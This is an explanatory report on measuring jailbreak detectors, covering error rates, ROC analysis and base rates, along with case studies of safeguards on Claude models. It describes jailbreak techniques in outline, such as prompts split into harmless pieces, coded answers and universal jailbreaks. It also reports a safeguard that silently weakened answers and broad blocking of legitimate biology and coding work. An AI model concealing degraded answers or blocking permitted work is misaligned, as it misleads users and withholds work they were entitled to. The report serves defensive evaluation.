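# Evaluating jailbreak detectors at high detection and low false-alarm rates

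## What a jailbreak detector does and how its errors are counted

A jailbreak detector is a classifier that monitors the inputs or outputs of a large language model and flags attempts to obtain harmful help. Developers train models such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, meant to get that help anyway. Detectors work separately from this training. Each one assigns a score to a prompt or a response, and the company running the model decides how high the score must be to trigger any action. A safeguard is the complete system that the company builds from one or more detectors.

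Like a spam filter, a jailbreak detector makes two kinds of error. It misses some attacks, and it raises false alarms about some people who wanted nothing harmful. A stricter setting reduces misses but causes more false alarms, so an evaluation has to measure both together.

### Why developers add detectors to a model that already refuses

Refusal training alone often fails against a determined user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested this at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, with thousands of jailbreak attempts on ten questions about chemical weapons. The attempts used techniques absent from their classifiers' training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone refused 14% of the attempts. With classifiers on its inputs and outputs, the system refused over 95%. The team had first discarded every prompt that failed even against a model with no refusal training,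 so the 14% covers only attacks that worked on such a model. A sample of real-world attempts would include many more that fail.

A further test in the same paper added the layers one at a time. The prompts came from red-teamers, people whom Anthropic paid to attack the system. About 16% of these prompts succeeded against a model without refusal training and about 14% against one with it. An input classifier cut the figure to 2%, and an output classifier on top of that cut it to 0.5%. (The starting figure is low probably because the red-teamers had reworded the questions so heavily that even an unrestricted model gave little harmful detail.)

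Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but its competitors have arrived at the same design. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that current methods of training models to reject harmful queries are not robust enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stack of model refusals, classifiers and offline detection.

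A separate classifier is also easier to change than the model. Sharma and colleagues generate their training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, so they can address a new threat by editing the list and retraining the classifier, without changing the model. An attacker must also get past both the classifier and the model. In *SoK*, a survey of these systems, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count a jailbreak as successful only if the detector allows the exchange and the model still produces harmful content.

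### What each type reads and returns

| Detector | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The prompt alone | One score, before the model answers |
| Output classifier | The response alone | One score at the end, or a running score as the response grows |
| Exchange classifier | The response together with its prompt | A score for the prompt, then a running score for the response |
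| Probe | The guarded model's internal activations | A score for the whole prompt, or one at each token |
| Prompted language model | Any text that the operator places under a written instruction | A verdict in words, such as "safe" or "unsafe" |

An input classifier can stop a request before the model processes it. An output classifier acts later but can use the model's actual answer. Sharma and colleagues built an output classifier that estimates, at every token (a word or fragment of a word), how likely the full response is to be harmful. The system cuts the response off at the first estimate above the threshold.

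Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor to Anthropic's earlier paper, found that input classifiers missed requests broken into harmless-looking pieces, and that output classifiers missed answers in disguised language that makes sense only when read with the prompt. They addressed both problems with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then scores the response, batch by batch, in the context of that prompt. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is roughly half the rate, though two vulnerabilities are too few to give a reliable ratio. The exchange classifier also took about 50% more compute to run.

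The names vary between papers. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which describes a safety classifier from Meta, distinguishes "prompt classification" from "response classification". In response classification, the model also receives the user's message, so it is an exchange classifier in this report's terms.

A probe works on different material. As a language model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on those. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results together with a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

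score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the weights, b the constant and σ the squeezing function. The guarded model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues put the addition at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, compared with about 8 billion to run a separate small language model on the same token. But only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe. The term "probe" doesn't specify which text the detector covers. The Gemini probes in the paper by Kramár and colleagues cover prompts, while Anthropic's cover the exchange.

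Unlike the other detectors, a prompted language model returns a decision without a score. Kramár and colleagues, for example, give Gemini a detection instruction followed by the text, then parse the reply without applying a threshold. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes a discrete label as the usual output of existing guardrails. But a language model picks its reply from a set of probabilities over possible tokens, and an operator who can read those probabilities can often recover a score. For Llama Guard, the score is the probability of the first token, "safe" or "unsafe". The method in *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of the most likely tokens containing "yes", does the same for "no", and derives the model's confidence from the two sums. Without access to the probabilities, the operator has a single setting and can make it stricter or looser only by rewriting the instruction.

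### From a score to a decision

A detector with one threshold flags anything that scores above it. In a streaming system, a score above the threshold at any token stops the response, so errors are counted using each response's highest score.

The operator decides separately what happens after a flag, and may block the request. Anthropic's help page for Claude Opus 5 describes two responses: for some topics, the system re-runs the request on a less capable model and shows a notice, while it blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning outright. According to Anthropic's developer guide, a classifier block and a refusal by the model itself return the same "refusal" code, and a separate field identifies the classifier responsible. A tester who ignores that field will count the model's refusals as the detector's blocks.

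The operator may instead escalate the item to a slower and more accurate detector, an arrangement called a cascade. Kramár and colleagues' system clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the ones in between to a language model. Or the operator may only log the flag for later review. Cunningham and colleagues measured their final system in a shadow deployment, which scores live traffic without acting on the scores.

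How much a false alarm harms the user depends on this choice. Wrongly logging a request has no immediate effect on the user, but wrongly blocking one can disrupt their work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to cybersecurity. The user may not have typed the flagged text, since the checks on Claude Fable 5 also cover memory, files and web search results, according to Anthropic's support pages. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 could give deliberately weakened answers to some requests without telling the user, who then cannot distinguish a false alarm from a poor answer.

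### Counting the four outcomes

Suppose a detector has scored ten attacks and ten benign prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores are invented, and there are few enough to check by hand.

- Attacks: 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.76, 0.69, 0.58, 0.43, 0.27
- Benign: 0.85, 0.62, 0.49, 0.38, 0.31, 0.22, 0.17, 0.12, 0.08, 0.03

With the threshold at 0.65, every item falls into one of four cells.

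| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 7 true positives | 3 false negatives (misses) |
| **Benign** | 1 false positive (false alarm) | 9 true negatives |

The usual measures are all ratios of these cells:

- **True-positive rate (TPR), or detection rate:** the share of attacks that the detector flags, 7/10 or 70%.
- **False-positive rate (FPR), or false-alarm rate:** the share of benign items that it flags, 1/10 or 10%.
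- **Precision:** the share of flagged items that are attacks, 7/8 or 87.5%.
- **Base rate:** the share of all items that are attacks, 10/20 or 50%.
- **Accuracy:** the share of all items that land in the right cell, (7 + 9)/20 or 80%.

TPR and FPR each use one row of the table, so doubling the number of benign prompts, with the same mix of scores, would change neither. Precision and accuracy combine the rows, so they change with the base rate even when the detector stays the same. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, is 0.78 here and also changes with the base rate.

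Two related measures are easy to confuse with these rates. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly. In the example it is 8/20, or 40%, which is four times the FPR. The flag rate is close to the FPR only when attacks are rare. The attack success rate, as Wang and colleagues define it, is the share of attempts that get past the guardrail and draw a harmful response. It can be much lower than the miss rate of 30%, because the model may refuse attacks that the detector missed.

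The meaning of "attack" in the table also depends on whether the detector classifies prompts or responses. When a model refuses a harmful request, the prompt is harmful but the response is not, so an input classifier should flag the item and an output classifier should not. Inan and colleagues had their annotators label prompts and responses separately for this reason. Of 13,997 prompts and as many responses, the annotators labeled 7,228 prompts and 6,550 responses as safe.

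### The ROC curve and the area under it

The threshold of 0.65 was arbitrary. Lowering it from the top of the scale to the bottom gives the detector's full range of behaviour.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Benign flagged | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.87 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 70% |
| 0.65 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.55 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
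| 0.40 | 9 | 3 | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.00 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Each row's pair of TPR and FPR is an operating point. Accuracy is the same at three of these points, although the number of blocked benign prompts triples. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds. *An introduction to ROC analysis* (2006) recounts that doctors used such plots to judge diagnostic tests well before machine-learning researchers adopted them. The curve can be drawn by hand from the merged list of scores, sorted from highest to lowest. It starts at the lower left and moves one step up for each attack and one step right for each benign prompt.

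```
TPR
1.0   .   .   .   .   .   o   o   o   o   o   o
0.9   .   .   .   o   o   o   .   .   .   .   .
0.8   .   .   o   o   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
0.7   .   o   o   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
0.6   .   o   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
0.5   .   o   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
0.4   o   o   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
0.3   o   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
0.2   o   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
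0.1   o   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
0.0   o   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
     0.0 0.1 0.2 0.3 0.4 0.5 0.6 0.7 0.8 0.9 1.0  FPR
```

A detector that assigned scores at random would follow the diagonal from lower left to upper right, give or take chance.

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the plot in one number. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained that this number is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. To calculate it, they compare every positive with every negative, assign each pair 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ if the two tie and 0 if the positive scores lower, and take the average.

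Ten attacks and ten benign prompts make 100 pairs. The four highest-scoring attacks outscore all ten benign prompts, which gives 40 correct pairs. The attacks at 0.82, 0.76 and 0.69 each outscore every benign prompt except the one at 0.85, which adds 27. The attack at 0.58 outscores eight benign prompts, the one at 0.43 outscores seven and the one at 0.27 outscores five. The total is 87, so the AUC is 0.87. The area can also be measured directly. The staircase has ten columns, each 0.1 wide, with heights of 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 followed by five of 1.0, so the area under it is also 0.87.

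Hanley and McNeil applied the recipe to one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans on a five-point scale and got 0.893. Ties were common because the scale had only five ratings, and they will also be common when a language model rates prompts from one to five.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all twenty scores would change every useful threshold but leave the AUC at 0.87. For the same reason, a high AUC is not evidence that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of an attack.

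A detector in the upper-left corner of the plot, where FPR is 0 and TPR is 1, catches every attack and never interrupts a legitimate request. A point's distance from the left edge shows how often ordinary users have their work blocked or delayed, and its distance from the top edge shows how often attacks get past the detector. The example curve leaves the left edge at a TPR of 40% and reaches the top edge at an FPR of 50%, so blocking none of the ten benign prompts means missing six of the ten attacks, and catching all ten attacks means blocking five benign prompts. The example has no points between an FPR of 0 and one of 10% because, with only ten benign prompts, each false alarm raises the FPR by 10 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On the plot above, that setting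 would lie a hundredth of a column from the left edge.

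## Deciding how many misses and false alarms are acceptable

An operator that screens ten million benign requests a day at an FPR of 0.1% would raise 10,000 false alarms. Whether that is too many depends on what the detector catches.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose that 100 of a million requests are attacks, an invented base rate of 0.01%. A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% catches 95 of the attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 benign requests. Its precision is 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%, so a person reviewing the flags would read about 105 benign requests for every attack.

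Catching all 100 attacks would raise the precision only to 1.0%. Reducing the FPR to 0.05% would raise it to about 16%, because the detector would produce only about 500 false alarms while catching the same 95 attacks.

The general formula, with π for the base rate, is:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, applied this formula to a related problem. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in material that its tools return, such as an email, and the detectors look for signs of this in the record of the agent's actions. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was only 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every real one. That precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when only the share of hard negatives among the harmless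 sessions changed. An attack rate of 2% is high, 200 times the one assumed above. With attacks in 0.1% of sessions, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision of about 0.4%.

Operators rarely know their base rate precisely, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. The detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 0.05% would have a precision of about 2% at 10 attacks per million requests, 16% at 100 and 66% at 1,000.

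Precision matters most to the people who handle the flags, while the FPR determines how often users run into false alarms. Someone who sends 50 benign requests a day would get a false alarm every two days on average at an FPR of 1%, and every 40 days at 0.05%. Long automated tasks are affected more. If a detector checks each of 200 benign steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one interruption is 87% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower.

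### How accuracy, precision and F1 hide the problem

A detector that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate in the example, because it classifies all 999,900 benign requests correctly and misses only 100 attacks. The detectors with FPRs of 1% and 0.05% have lower accuracies, 99.0% and 99.95%. To be more accurate than the detector that flags nothing, a detector must catch more attacks than it raises false alarms, which means a precision above 50%. At a TPR of 95%, that requires an FPR below 0.0095%, or about one benign request in 10,500.

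In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett warn that accuracy is misleading for any rare event. If ordinary cases outnumber the interesting ones by 999 to 1, always guessing "ordinary" is 99.9% accurate. They add that accuracy treats misses and false alarms as equally serious, and they find it hard to imagine a field where that is true.

Many benchmarks contain about as many attacks as benign prompts. On such a set the useless detector scores only 50%, but precision becomes misleading instead. Suppose a paper reports 99% precision at 95% TPR on a half-and-half set. Rearranging the formula with π at one half gives the FPR:

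FPR = TPR · (1 − precision) / precision = 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.96%

In the traffic above, that means about 9,600 false alarms for 95 attacks. The reported precision of 99% becomes about 1%.

F1 has the same problem, and it can also rank detectors in an order that few operators would choose. The table compares three hypothetical detectors, first on a test set of half jailbreaks and half benign requests, then on the million requests.

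| TPR | FPR | F1, half-and-half set | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.969 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.974 | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 97% | 1% | 0.980 | 97 | 9,999 | 1.0% |

A twentyfold difference in false alarms changes F1 by only 0.005. The detector with the best F1 catches two more attacks than the one in the middle row but raises about 9,500 more false alarms. In a test set that is half attacks and half benign requests, one percentage point of TPR covers as many items as one percentage point of FPR. In the traffic, one percentage point of TPR is one attack, while one percentage point of FPR is 9,999 benign requests.

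Test sets like this are common in research on attack detection. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent-hijacking detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and that none of the evaluations varied that share. The problem predates language models. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used performance measures at least partly unsuited to the task. It recommends precision and recall (another name for TPR) for rare events, but warns that both can mislead when the test set contains an inflated share of attacks. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but its average includes false-alarm rates that no operator would accept.

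### Why the detector must also catch nearly everything

An operator could meet any limit on false alarms by flagging almost nothing. But a modest true positive rate (TPR) is risky because attackers can try again. Even if a detector catches 95% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets past is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

| TPR per try | At least one miss in 20 tries | At least one miss in 100 tries |
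|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% |

To keep the chance of a miss in 20 tries down to 5%, the detector would need a TPR of about 99.7%. (A miss is not yet a successful attack, because the model may still refuse.)

Independence is a strong assumption, and the real chance of a miss can be lower or higher than it implies. If an attacker sends the same prompt 20 times to a detector that always gives the same text the same score, the chance of a miss stays at 5%. Now suppose the detector always catches attacks from 19 of 20 families and never catches the last. Its average TPR is still 95%, but an attacker who tries each family once is certain to get through. Real attackers probably fall somewhere between these cases, since they vary their prompts and learn from what the detector blocks. You can't tell from the average TPR which case applies. *Beyond AUROC*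 (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that read a model's internals, recommends reporting the TPR separately for each attack family at a strict false-positive budget.

Misses are also linked over time, because an attacker who finds a gap will use it again. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour. After an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, most of their next hundred requests will succeed, even if the detector's measured detection rate is 95%.

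The operator can act on the account as well as the request. If it suspends an account at the first flag, an attacker facing a 95% TPR has a 5% chance of getting anything past the detector before losing the account. If it waits for the third flag, the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Under that three-flag rule, an attacker with seven accounts has a 66% chance, so suspension limits attackers only to the extent that new accounts are hard to get.

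It also makes false alarms much more harmful. Suppose a legitimate user sends 1,000 requests in a year, and accounts are suspended at the third flag. If errors are independent and the FPR is 1%, the user can expect ten false alarms and is almost certain to be suspended. At an FPR of 0.05%, the chance of suspension is about 1.4%. In practice, false alarms cluster on certain users, so a virology student would face a far higher risk than someone asking for recipes. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same problem in network security. Because so few users are hackers, acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to both.

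So account rules do weaken the repeated-attempts argument, but an operator can afford them only if its FPR is already very low.

### Fixing one rate and measuring the other

An evaluation can reduce this trade-off to a single number by fixing the FPR at the highest the operator will accept and reporting the TPR, or by fixing the TPR at the lowest the operator will accept and reporting the FPR. For the ten attacks and ten benign prompts in the earlier example, an FPR limit of 10% gives a TPR of 70%, and a required TPR of 90% gives an FPR of 30%. Both numbers come from the same curve, but they can rank detectors differently when the detectors' curves cross. Provost and Fawcett plot three classifiers under three FPR limits, and a different classifier has the highest TPR under each limit.

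The argument for starting with false alarms comes largely from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would only fall to 58%, so Axelsson called the false-alarm rate the limiting factor. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, with the records grouped into 100,000 events, the installation would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. He expected the security officer to stop paying attention well before false alarms became that frequent. His evidence came from studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills,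 because nobody had run the experiment for intrusion detection.

The officer's patience matters less when the detector blocks requests automatically. Axelsson's argument therefore applies most directly to flags that people review.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for measuring membership inference attacks by their TPR at a low FPR. These attacks try to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data, and earlier papers had scored them by accuracy or AUC. To show the problem with those scores, the team tested a simple attack that guesses "member" whenever the model fits an example unusually well. It was right 60% of the time on a balanced set, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of examples where it was most confident, and its TPR was 0% at an FPR of 0.1%. They recommended plotting the full ROC curve on logarithmic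 axes, with the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, as an optional summary. They preferred this to precision because the share of members in the population is often unknown, just as jailbreak testers often don't know what share of inputs are attacks. *LeakBoost* (2026), a later membership inference paper, still uses TPR at low FPR as a primary metric.

A jailbreak evaluator can borrow this strict FPR but also has to demand a high TPR. Carlini and colleagues could treat a very low TPR as a serious result because a membership inference attack succeeds even if it confidently exposes only 0.1% of people. A jailbreak detector with that TPR would miss 99.9% of attacks.

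The opposite convention is common in out-of-distribution detection, where a system must detect inputs unlike its training data. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, reported the FPR at 95% TPR, which their method cut from 34.7% to 4.3% in one test. The label can be misleading because they counted normal images as the positives. Their detector accepted 95% of normal images and 4.3% of unfamiliar ones, so in this report's terms, it had a miss rate of 4.3% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

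In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) counted anomalies, rather than normal inputs, as positives. Their "FPR95" is the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of anomalies, which is the definition that matters for jailbreaks. They argued that a single strict threshold makes it easier to tell strong detectors apart. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their training method raised the AUC from 89.3% to 97.8% and cut the FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5%. Despite this large improvement, a jailbreak detector with the same figures would still flag almost one benign request in ten.

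For everyday moderation, fixing the FPR is usually better. The operator can estimate how many interruptions its users or reviewers will tolerate, and can measure the FPR on ordinary traffic. A single missed insult or spam message does limited damage. For misuse that could be catastrophic, such as help with a biological weapon, it makes more sense to fix the TPR first and then measure how many harmless requests are flagged. The customary 95% is too low here, because the chance of at least one miss grows with repeated attempts.

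Fixing the TPR at 95% or 99% also has a weakness, because the figure covers only the attacks in the test set, and the people the operator most fears may use others. An FPR measured on last week's traffic predicts next week's FPR much better than a TPR measured on last year's jailbreaks predicts the TPR on next week's attacks. An evaluation for catastrophic misuse should therefore name the attacks used to measure its TPR and report the FPR beside it.

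The same detector can serve both purposes. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a system for finding malicious software packages. For the maintainers of PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, the system ran at an FPR of 0.1% and produced about 2.5 correct alerts and 2.2 false ones a day. For a company checking the packages it used, the researchers set the detection rate at 90%, which corresponded to an FPR of 10% in their tests. That FPR would produce too many false alerts for a public service to handle, but the company had far fewer packages to check. It saw only 1.24 false alerts a day, which took one engineer a few minutes to review.

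### Putting a price on each error

If the operator can put a cost on each error, it can calculate the best operating point. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per request, in the form that Provost and Fawcett give, is:

cost = π · (1 − TPR) · M + (1 − π) · FPR · F

Lowering the threshold raises the TPR by some amount ΔTPR and the FPR by some amount ΔFPR. The change saves π · ΔTPR · M in misses and adds (1 − π) · ΔFPR · F in false alarms. The two are equal when:

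ΔTPR / ΔFPR = (1 − π) · F / (π · M)

The right-hand side is the slope of a line of constant total cost on the ROC plot. Lowering the threshold reduces the total cost where the curve is steeper than this line and increases it where the curve is flatter. The best operating point is where a line of this slope, moved in from the upper-left corner, first touches the curve.

Provost and Fawcett give an example with five negatives for every positive. If the two errors cost the same, the slope is 5. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5. On the twenty-item example curve, a slope of 5 selects the point with a TPR of 40% and no false alarms. With the same detector and traffic, a slope of 1/5 selects the point that catches every attack but blocks half the benign prompts.

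When attacks are rare, the slope is large unless a miss is much worse than a false alarm. With 100 attacks per million requests, the slope is 9,999 · F/M. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, almost no detector would be worth running. The slope falls to about 1 when a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and to about 0.01 when it is a million times as bad.

The comparison is easier to grasp as the number of extra false alarms for each extra attack caught. Suppose one threshold gives a TPR of 95% at an FPR of 0.05%, and a lower one gives 99% at 1%. In a million requests containing 100 attacks, the lower threshold catches four more attacks and raises about 9,500 more false alarms, or about 2,375 for each extra attack. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than 2,375 times as much harm as a false alarm. Missing a request for a rude joke plainly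 doesn't do that much harm, but missing a request that might advance a weapons programme easily could.

If the base rate and the cost of a miss are each uncertain by a factor of ten, the slope given by the formula is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Provost and Fawcett's method deals with this uncertainty by keeping every classifier that would be best under some combination of costs and base rates. The formula also counts errors separately for each request, although one universal jailbreak can lead to many harmful answers. Attackers can also respond to the threshold by changing their methods or going elsewhere, which changes π. Most operators will find a false-positive budget easier to defend than a cost per miss, but the budget still implies a cost ratio, which is worth calculating.

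### When more false alarms are worth accepting

The formula supports a larger false-alarm budget when a miss could be disastrous (M is very large) or when a false alarm does little harm (F is small). Anthropic cited both reasons in its handling of Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company gave only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says it deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, and that this "safety margin" was much larger than in any earlier launch. It acknowledged that users would find the false alarms frustrating, but said the margin let it offer the model's other abilities widely.

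Setting the threshold low enough to block some harmless requests also gives some protection against attacks that no test set contained. Many jailbreaks make a request look only somewhat safer than it is. With this margin, such a jailbreak may get only harmless requests past the detector, which still blocks the dangerous ones.

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Its statement doesn't include an FPR, so outsiders can't calculate how much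 false alarms increased.

Anthropic said this bypass could do little harm, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and the work involved was routine defence. The technology news site Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but noted that it knew few of the specifics. If they are right, the direct harm from a miss would hardly justify interrupting programmers more often. But the bypass also led to nearly three weeks without the product, and a company will count that as part of the loss from a miss. M can therefore be quite different for an operator than for society.

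The case for a large M is stronger in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The blocking affected mostly legitimate users, and it did more than irritate them. Anthropic conceded that even after a later update, Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

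Anthropic kept F down by sending blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. That model was Opus 4.8 at the redeployment and Opus 5 by August. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, against 17.6% of those its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The gap is only a rough measure of what users lose, because the diverted tasks may have differed in difficulty. Blocking those tasks outright would have scored zero on them.

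A fallback does little harm only if users know about it. Fable 5's safeguards on the development of frontier language models originally weakened its answers without notice. After complaints, Anthropic made these safeguards visible to users and told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

Sending flags to human reviewers shifts the burden of a false alarm from the user to the reviewers. At two minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 336 hours to read the 10,094 flags in the example, and about 20 hours to read the 595 flags at an FPR of 0.05%. Low precision can also undo the benefit of human review if reviewers start dismissing real attacks along with the false alarms, as Axelsson expected his security officer to do.

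A wide margin at launch can be narrowed later. On August 7 Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. That figure measures the drop in the flag rate, not the FPR. Anthropic had also rewritten the rules on which biology content to allow. It said the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no detection rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a decision to block less.

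## Choosing the benign and attack examples

Measuring TPR and FPR requires test examples that are already sorted into attacks and benign requests. Some of the choices made in sorting them change the measured rates more than replacing the detector would.

### What counts as a positive

An evaluation can count as positive any prompt written in the form of an attack, any request for harmful help, or any response that gives usable harmful help. A request for a cooking recipe inside a known jailbreak template fits only the first definition. If the model refuses a plain question about making a nerve agent, that example fits only the second.

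A test set of jailbreaks on one side and ordinary questions on the other doesn't separate the first two definitions, because every attack in it is both harmful and attack-shaped. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, separated them in a benchmark called BELLS. It sorts prompts along two axes, harmfulness (benign, borderline or harmful) and form (direct or jailbreak). The team gathered 990 direct prompts, 330 at each level of harmfulness, and produced more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. The results for LLM Guard, an open-source detector, show why the second axis matters:

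| | Asked directly | In jailbreak form |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | 0.2% flagged | 79.9% flagged |
| **Benign request** | 0.0% flagged | Not part of the score |

(The paper's main results table appears to have the headings of its two detection columns swapped. These figures follow its breakdown by harm category, where LLM Guard catches almost no direct requests.)

A conventional test would use only the upper-right and lower-left cells and give a TPR of 79.9% with no false alarms. But the detector missed nearly every harmful question that came without a jailbreak. This is partly because the tested LLM Guard component is designed to find jailbreaks, though Mariaccia and colleagues argue that a real misuse filter has to handle both jailbreaks and plain harmful questions.

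BELLS leaves the cell for benign requests in jailbreak form empty because the team considered them ambiguous. Its score therefore doesn't measure false alarms on such requests. In an accompanying blog post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the researchers wrote that specialised detectors flagged every question in a jailbreak template, even one asking for a hot-chocolate recipe. The score combines the other three cells, with a weight of one quarter on each of the two detection rates and one half on 1 − FPR. LLM Guard gets 0.70, while a detector that flags nothing and one that flags everything both get 0.50.

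In *BELLS-O*, the benchmark's successor, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) applied the same set of jailbreak techniques to 620 harmful and 100 benign requests, and labelled each resulting prompt as harmful or benign according to the original request. LLM Guard flagged 55.7% of the harmful prompts and 56.6% of the benign ones. PIGuard, another dedicated detector, flagged 53.5% and 52.3%. On these prompts, both detectors respond to the jailbreak technique and ignore the request. GPT-5.2, given a short instruction to classify prompts as harmful or benign, flagged 84.4% of the harmful prompts and 7.8% of the benign ones.

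An operator might still want to flag the hot-chocolate recipe, because few ordinary users type jailbreak templates and an attacker may test one on a harmless question first. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues' input classifier flags any attempt to teach the model a code, whatever the coded message contains, because an output classifier can't judge an answer it can't read. So the same harmless request in code would not count toward the BELLS score, but would be a false alarm in BELLS-O and a correct detection at Anthropic.

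Each policy is defensible, but FPRs measured under different policies can't be compared. For most operators, defining an attack as a harmful request is better for an input classifier, because it matches what they want to prevent. They can then separately report how often the classifier flags benign requests written as jailbreaks.

Output and exchange classifiers need labels on the responses, which are harder to get because someone has to judge whether an answer would be of any use. In their automated tests, Sharma and colleagues compared each answer with a list of key points from an unrestricted model's answers. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the answer wasn't a refusal and covered at least a quarter of the topics, including at least two harmful ones. This kind of grading is imperfect. In the team's earlier red-teaming exercise, which used a similar method, some participants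 scored points with very long answers full of loosely related technical detail.

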